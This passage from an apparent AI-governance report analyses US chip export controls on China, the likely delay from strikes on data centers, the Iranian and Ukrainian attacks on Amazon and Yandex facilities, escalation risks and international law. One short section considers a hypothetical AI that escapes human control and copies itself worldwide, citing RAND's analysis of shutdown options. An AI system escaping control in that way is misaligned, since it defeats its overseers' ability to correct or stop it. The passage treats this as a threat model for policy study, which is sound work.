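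Congress may go further. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government still decides case by case whether to allow sales of the H200, which is a generation older.

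### Evidence that the controls bind

As the first section noted, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Qwen3-Max in 2025, less than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 by early 2023.

Export controls are only one cause of this gap. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would probably have less compute even if they could buy any chip they wanted. But the smuggling trade suggests that the controls also limit them, because few buyers would use smugglers if they could order the same chips from Nvidia.

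Chinese developers also complain of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

The clearest recent evidence comes from Moonshot. The company dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center the week BIS announced its rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to the Business Times report mentioned earlier. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, so the company's typical lag would grow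 by about three months even if each release came as close to the frontier as before.

Nvidia has tightened supply as well. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company had required its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business. The black-market price of a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, had meanwhile surged to $2.8 million.

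### Smuggled, rented and homemade chips

Researchers have estimated smuggling from court cases, news investigations and trade records.

| Source | Period | Estimate | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 10% of training capacity acquired that year (1 to 40%) |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About a third of the total |
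| Epoch AI, alleged cases only | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Not given |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024 to 2025 | More than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | Not given |

The ranges are wide because so little can be observed. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also started from known cases, and its lower bound is close to the number of chips in them. The Malaysian figure comes from a mismatch in official statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charged more.

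Even on this evidence, smuggling has not come close to closing the gap. Adding 660,000 H100-equivalents to China's legal and domestic chips would raise its share of the world's AI compute from just over 5 percent to about 9 percent. The five largest American owners had 71 percent.

Renting may have supplied China with more compute than smuggling, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, and starts from that figure to find an upper limit on Chinese rentals. If Chinese companies had rented a tenth of those, they would have gained more compute than Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using rented compute without something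 like mandatory customer checks.

A few smuggled chips may also be for rent inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers, which Bloomberg found in documents whose accuracy Moonshot disputes.

Chinese chipmakers are a longer-term challenge to the controls. Chan reports that they supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of it from Huawei, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Their market share exaggerates their progress, because the controls also stopped Nvidia from selling many of its chips in China. In 2026 Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Each is much slower than Nvidia's best chip, so Huawei connects hundreds of its own into systems that use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

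Chinese chipmakers lack ASML's newest machines, so they have to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment. This ruins more chips, raises costs and limits how many they can make. They hope to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

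Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the growth of China's chip industry in the long run. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since the government set a goal in 2014 of leading the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to help domestic chipmakers by buying their chips and adapting software to them.

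The shortage has also pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 but scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with GPT-4's 126. American developers made similar gains over the same period, and they can copy any method that a Chinese company publishes. As Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a new technique. However, more efficient methods weaken any fixed cap on compute, so controls that encourage people to invent and publish them have a drawback for anyone who wants to cap compute everywhere.

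### What the lag can and cannot show

Epoch AI's January 2026 comparison of models released since 2023 found that Chinese models lagged the US frontier by seven months on average and never by less than four. Every frontier model in that period came from the United States. More recent estimates of the lag depend heavily on the measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated several for Moonshot's Kimi K3, using a preliminary score on Epoch's index.

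| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, long-term trends | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, long-term trends | 6.1 months |
| Forecast time for a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months |

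The first index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 is especially good. Most of the estimates measure how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese one. The forecast in the last row instead predicts how long China will take to match an American model released in April 2026, which gives a longer lag if progress at the frontier has recently sped up.

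These numbers don't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips. Without controls, Chinese models might have matched or even surpassed American ones, in which case a seven-month lag would be a considerable success. They might also have been seven months behind anyway, for lack of money or experienced researchers.

A rough calculation gives some idea of what a compute shortage is worth. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's compute, close to Epoch AI's estimates, and equally good methods. As calculated earlier, larger training runs and a threefold yearly gain from better methods together give the frontier the equivalent of 15 times more compute each year, so the Chinese developer trails by

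log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years,

or about ten months. If methods improve sixtyfold a year, the answer is about five months. The observed average of seven months falls within this range, so it is consistent with a shortage of compute that really does hold China back. Distillation would shorten the predicted lag, and poorer data would lengthen it. The calculation also implies that cutting a rival's compute by another factor of ten would delay it by only five to ten months more.

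Copying is another possible explanation. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the same House committee that distillation would naturally keep Chinese models consistently a few months behind, while independent innovation would be very unlikely to do so. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, so it has not been all that consistent. Ho instead explains its relative stability by saying that the compute gap has probably not changed much.

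If Mahmood is right, the lag depends mostly on how quickly Chinese developers can learn from American models. Changing their chip supply would have little effect on it unless they had too few chips even to copy those models. The cause of the lag also affects what would happen if American companies paused. A developer that depends on copying would slow down soon afterward, while one with its own methods and enough compute would overtake them.

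The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Chinese companies could build a model that matches an American one on every test and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many AI systems for research. Ho expects the research use to matter more in the next few years, since developers with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own work. The controls could then widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

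### What carries over to a worldwide cap

Four years of export controls support the claim that a government can, by controlling a few points in the supply chain, keep a large, rich and technically skilled country short of advanced chips, even when that country's companies are willing to pay smugglers for them. A global cap depends on this being possible.

But export controls can work despite leaks that would defeat a cap. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would have little effect on the American lead. If 1 percent of them, about 6,600 H100-equivalents, ended up in one secret cluster, they could exceed the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than five days. BIS also took four years to restrict overseas chip rentals. A treaty body would have to respond much faster, because better methods would keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model.

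Smuggling might be less of a problem under a treaty that China had signed. Today the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce American rules against its own companies. If it feared superintelligence, it would want to find hidden clusters on its territory, and its police could do so far more easily than American export officials. The present smuggling rate is therefore a better guide to what would happen in countries that refused to join than in countries that joined.

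A worldwide cap would also change how Chinese developers catch up. They now learn from American models, which the controls do not restrict, but under a cap they would have no newer models to copy. The seven-month lag is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone would evade a cap. The controls have also done little to reduce the danger from the most capable models, since all of those have come from the United States, which imposed the controls.

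A cap would also need steadier support than the controls have had. American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times, partly because companies and allies objected to losing business. A halt would cost American developers far more than lost sales to China, so they would presumably push harder to relax it.

The controls may have made a treaty harder to negotiate. When Congress moved the three bills into the defense package in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Later that month, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, analysts warned that threats of sanctions could wreck efforts to start a US-China dialogue on AI safety (CTV News, *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*). China might treat a cap as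 another attempt to keep it behind, especially if the United States proposed one while the US was ahead.

The draft treaty relies on denying chips to countries that do not join, which works only while its members control the supply. If export controls help China build a complete chip industry of its own, the United States and its allies will lose much of that control. They could then keep chips from nonmembers only if China also agreed to withhold them.

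## What destroying data centers would achieve

Unlike export controls, which keep new chips from a rival, an attack destroys chips the rival already has. The draft treaty and MAIM both keep military strikes as a fallback, so part of the case for each depends on how long a strike would delay AI development. Evidence on this question emerged in 2026 from a quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese computing power, and from strikes on working data centers by Iran and by Ukraine.

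### How long a large attack might delay AI

The 2026 model estimates that attacks on computing power would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The model sets a level of effective compute at which superintelligence becomes possible, and then forecasts when each country will reach it from three inputs:

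- the growth of the world's stock of AI chips
- the share of those chips that each country holds
- the rate at which algorithms improve, which depends on the computing power available for research

A simulated attack removes some of a country's chips, and the delay is the extra time the country then takes to reach the target. The simulations vary how much the attacker destroys, whether the attacks continue, and what the government does with the surviving chips. In the simulations, China's share of the world's compute is assumed to fall from 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack. The 9 percent figure is close to the total given earlier for China's legal and smuggled chips.

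A single attack on existing chips achieves surprisingly little in the model, even if it destroys 90 percent of them. Most of the chips a fast-growing country will have in two years do not exist yet, so nobody can destroy them now. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect is. Suppose an attack destroys a share d of a country's compute, which would otherwise have grown by a factor of g each year. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, then after t years the country has

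1 − d / gᵗ

of the compute it would have had without the attack. The table applies this to a 90 percent loss.

| Yearly growth without an attack | Time to regain the level before the attack | Share of planned compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 70% | 90% |
| 2 times | 11 months | 55% | 78% |
| 1.25 times | Almost 3 years | 28% | 42% |

The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, as in the first row. At that rate, the country's stock would be only about five weeks behind schedule after two years. AI development would be delayed somewhat longer, because researchers would have lost months of experiments.

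To do much better, an attacker would have to keep destroying new data centers as they opened. In the model's most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of new computing power every month, in what amounts to a war with no planned end. Even so, no simulated attack launched in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Earlier attacks caused longer delays, but a government considering one would have much weaker evidence that the danger was real.

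### Pooling the chips that survive

The attacked government could also take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer. The model assumes the developer would receive 90 percent of them and stop using its own chips to serve customers.

Suppose the leading company has 20 percent of its country's AI compute and uses half of that to serve customers, which leaves 10 percent for research and training. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's chips and the company receives nine tenths of the rest, it has 9 percent of the original total for research and training, only slightly less than before. If the attack destroys half the chips instead, the company has 45 percent, more than four times what it previously had for research and training. In some of the model's milder scenarios, pooling the surviving chips similarly leaves the leading project better off than if nobody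 had attacked.

Pooling the surviving chips would deprive other users, such as banks, hospitals and smaller companies, of most of their remaining AI services. It would also be slower in practice than in the model, because the chips would be of different types, in different places and under contract to many customers. But large companies already train AI models across several sites, so distance alone would not prevent pooling.

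### What the estimate assumes

The model assumes that the attacked country keeps building at the planned pace. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for billion-dollar buildings that an enemy might bomb, but assumes that the government would step in. A rich government at war might well do so, but it would still have to buy chips while memory makers are sold out. Today's growth also can't continue forever, even without an attack. If growth had slowed to 25 percent a year by the time of the attack, the damage would last several times as long, as the table's last row shows.

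The model's assumptions about research matter at least as much. The model assumes that AI systems will increasingly do AI research themselves, so that better algorithms quickly make up for missing chips. Tadepalli's simulations showed that it is uncertain whether AI-run research can keep accelerating without more chips. Without that acceleration, losing chips would probably cause a longer delay. But fear of the acceleration is the main reason to consider an attack, so an attack would cause the shortest delay in the situation its supporters worry about most.

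The model also leaves out politics. An attack might frighten a government into negotiating, which would extend the delay well beyond the time needed to replace the chips, or it might just as well convince the government that it had to win. MIRI, whose researchers favor a halt, also questions whether sabotage can stop a rival from making progress.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms and hardware, along with distributed training, will eventually let developers advance the frontier without big data centers, at which point threats against those buildings would deter nobody. The evidence on distributed training suggests that point is still some years away.

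### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Further disruption in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

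Cloud companies protect customers by spreading each region's work over several separate groups of buildings, so that one group can fail without stopping the others. The damage in Bahrain was too widespread for that to work. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain and data stored only in one of its three UAE groups. By then, most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

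The attacks had little visible effect on Amazon's capacity elsewhere. The company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. It unveiled a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it announced the data loss.

The Iranian attacks changed what the UAE intends to build. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus of about ten square miles, but began revising the design after the war showed how exposed such a project would be, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller and better protected sites. Officials have also considered air defenses and underground buildings. According to 高, people familiar with the project said the first phase would still go ahead with some changes. The company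 building it says work is on schedule.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried to make investors hesitate and failed. That conclusion may be a little too confident, since Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes wartime delays and further Iranian threats. Insurance for these projects has also become more expensive, and no cloud company can promise its Gulf customers that the attacks are over. But the war does not explain every change of plan. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* notes that OpenAI has pulled back from data center projects in other countries too. On present evidence, the strikes made building in the Gulf slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

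### Yandex's data centers in Russia

In October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centers run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, over a few days. Kyiv called this a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt in the first attack. The outages also disrupted other companies' websites and some news outlets, and Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities.

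A month later, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the permanent loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes and reports that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Replacing the damaged equipment could take six months, and the industry expected the shortage to raise prices for servers and cloud services, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

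The effect on Russian AI is less clear. Two of the three data centers housed Yandex's supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Four specialists interviewed soon after the attacks were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) suggested that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. On October 26, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed, that it had moved them somewhere safer, and that it would keep training models on them, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so. But the specialists were judging the damage from a distance, and Yandex's admission that it permanently lost customers' data shows that it is not hiding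 everything.

If the chips had burned, the loss would have hurt Russia more than almost any other large country, because they are Nvidia A100s, an older American design that sanctions make very hard for Russia to replace. An attack does the most lasting damage to a country that already cannot buy chips, and such a country is unlikely to be near the frontier of AI. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that the strikes will have a minimal effect on the global AI race.

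### Why these attacks are a poor test

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's stated reason | Amazon's support for the US military | Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers |
| Permanent loss of data | Data held only in Bahrain or in one of three UAE groups | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
| Customers who kept their data | Most, by moving to other regions | All who used Yandex's backup tools |
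| Recovery | Unfinished after six months | About six months for new equipment |
| Known effect on frontier AI | None | None |

Iran and Ukraine were each trying to hurt an enemy and its supporters in a war already under way, not to stop a dangerous model. The data centers they hit mainly served ordinary customers, and nobody has reported that a frontier training run was in progress at any of them. The attacks therefore can't show how long a leading developer would need to resume a training run, or whether a competitor would overtake it.

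These cases also provide little evidence of how a great power would react. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, so it could not respond by starting one. Amazon is an American company, but the data centers attacked were in countries without nuclear weapons. A strike on a frontier developer in the United States or China would start a war with a government that could respond with nuclear missiles.

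Some findings probably carry over. Data survived the building's destruction if there was a copy elsewhere, and a developer would surely keep copies of its weights. Customers moved to other data centers, and a developer with spare capacity elsewhere could do the same. The UAE responded by spreading out and protecting its next project. If other countries did the same, data centers would lose some of the visibility that makes compute attractive to regulators. Inspectors could still visit an underground site if its owner agreed, but satellite images would show much less of it.

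### Lessons from attacks on nuclear programs

States have bombed nuclear facilities several times since the 1940s, so there is a longer record of those attacks than of attacks on data centers. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann reviewed that record and found that attacks had sometimes delayed a country's progress toward a bomb, though usually not by much, and that the conditions behind the more successful attacks might be hard to repeat.

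Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent, is the most debated case. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb before the attack but had no organized weapons program. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, though it also forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite this and a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the work ten years later.

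AI would be harder to set back than a nuclear program in one respect. Destroying a reactor also stops its output, and a country that loses its enriched uranium has to make more. A trained model's weights fit on a hard drive, so the model can survive the loss of every chip that produced it. Developers also save copies during training in case machines fail, so another cluster could resume an interrupted run from the last copy. Knowledge of methods would survive too, as it did among the Iraqi scientists, and AI researchers publish far more of their methods than those scientists did.

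A strike would have its best chance of working before a dangerous model existed, because a model that nobody has finished training can't leak. Iraq hid much of its program from inspectors for years, but a frontier training run would be harder to hide, at least with present methods, because it takes a great many chips in places that use a lot of electricity.

### Escalation and harm to civilians

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the destruction of data centers a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and notes that even sabotage has typically happened in wartime. In the 2026 model, a delay of several years would require hitting several dozen places in a country with nuclear weapons. A government could describe the destruction of one building as a limited warning, but it could hardly say that about dozens of attacks across a rival's homeland,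 which might look like the start of a general war.

Better security could also make force more likely. MAIM's supporters hope that states will rely on covert cyber sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers learned to resist such sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a state that wanted to keep deterring its rival might feel obliged to use them.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction, and a strike that delayed it by two years would let researchers remove a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point. Someone who thought extinction five times as bad as a nuclear war should then accept at most a 5 percent chance that the strike would cause a nuclear war. Delaney's estimates, given earlier, imply about a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down, though only some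 such confrontations would become nuclear. Under the same formula, someone who thinks extinction nearly certain, as Yudkowsky does, would accept a much higher chance of nuclear war.

The value of a delay also depends on how countries use it. They might use two years gained by treaty for safety research and inspections. A country whose data centers were attacked would probably move its AI work into secret military projects and rush to catch up, with less patience for safety tests and no desire to share results with the attacker. The estimate of a one-tenth reduction in risk may therefore be too high, and an attack could even increase the risk.

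Civilians would bear much of the damage. The attacks on three Yandex sites interrupted payments and navigation across Russia. Large AI companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and many data centers run AI alongside the ordinary computing of thousands of other firms. Destroying most of a country's AI compute would cut off hospitals, banks and public agencies that depend on it, and would kill or injure some data center workers. The developers' most valuable assets, their model weights and their staff's knowledge, might survive intact.

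### The law on such strikes

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's permission. The Council cannot authorize force against the United States or China, the leading AI powers, because each can veto its resolutions. The Charter permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers also accept it against an attack that is about to happen. They often apply a test from the 1837 *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed an American steamboat: the need to act must be instant and overwhelming, and leave no other choice. A training run that may or may not produce something dangerous in a few months would be very hard to fit into that test, especially while the two governments could still talk.

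Under the separate rules that apply once a war has begun, an army may attack only military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A data center that runs military systems can qualify even if most of its customers are civilians. Iran's stated reason has some legal basis in principle, but a company's work for an army does not make all of its buildings lawful targets. The attacker must also refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether civilian data has the same protection as the machines that hold it.

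Ukraine's stated reason for the strikes was that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers. Those attacks could not by themselves justify striking Russian ones, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both countries, prohibits reprisals against civilian property. The strikes would have been lawful only if the Yandex sites contributed to Russia's war effort, which is possible but is not the reason Ukraine gave.

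A data center that trains a general-purpose model for a private company doesn't fit well under the law on military objectives, because that law deals with advantages in an actual conflict and the reason to destroy the data center would be to prevent a future danger to everyone.

### When an AI has already escaped

A government might also consider destroying infrastructure if an AI system escaped human control and copied itself to computers around the world. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined drastic responses, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics over very large areas. He concluded that the available options might not work and would do enormous harm to the societies they were meant to protect.

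Because a finished model can run on a few chips, a shutdown would have to reach almost every suitable computer on Earth. It would also cut the communications and power that people needed to coordinate their response. By that stage, attacks on large data centers could reduce the number of copies running and perhaps slow the AI's work, but they would not reliably remove the AI.

### Vandalism by private groups

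Some people opposed to AI have committed crimes on their own initiative. In September 2026, vandals damaged two office buildings in Montreal, one belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and the other to an AI company that reports did not name. Police believed that about ten people took part, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). The graffiti called for attacks on data centers, but neither building was one. Officers questioned a woman they found nearby and released her without conditions.

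No report suggests that the damage affected either organization's AI work, and there is little reason to think it could have, because offices do not hold the computing power that trains large models. A more serious crime against a data center would not change much either. No site in Epoch AI's survey has more than about 8 percent of the capacity it mapped, and at 2025's rate of growth the world added that much computing power in less than a month. Such a crime could kill workers and cut off services, but the developer's models would still exist.

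Mila was also a strange target for anyone worried about catastrophe, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI. Attacks like this one make it easier for companies to present all their critics as dangerous, and people like Bengio then have to disown the attacks. Lawful opposition, such as local moratoria, has had far more effect on construction. Wilkins reports that by mid-August the "social risk" of building AI data centers threatened about $130 billion of investment in the United States.
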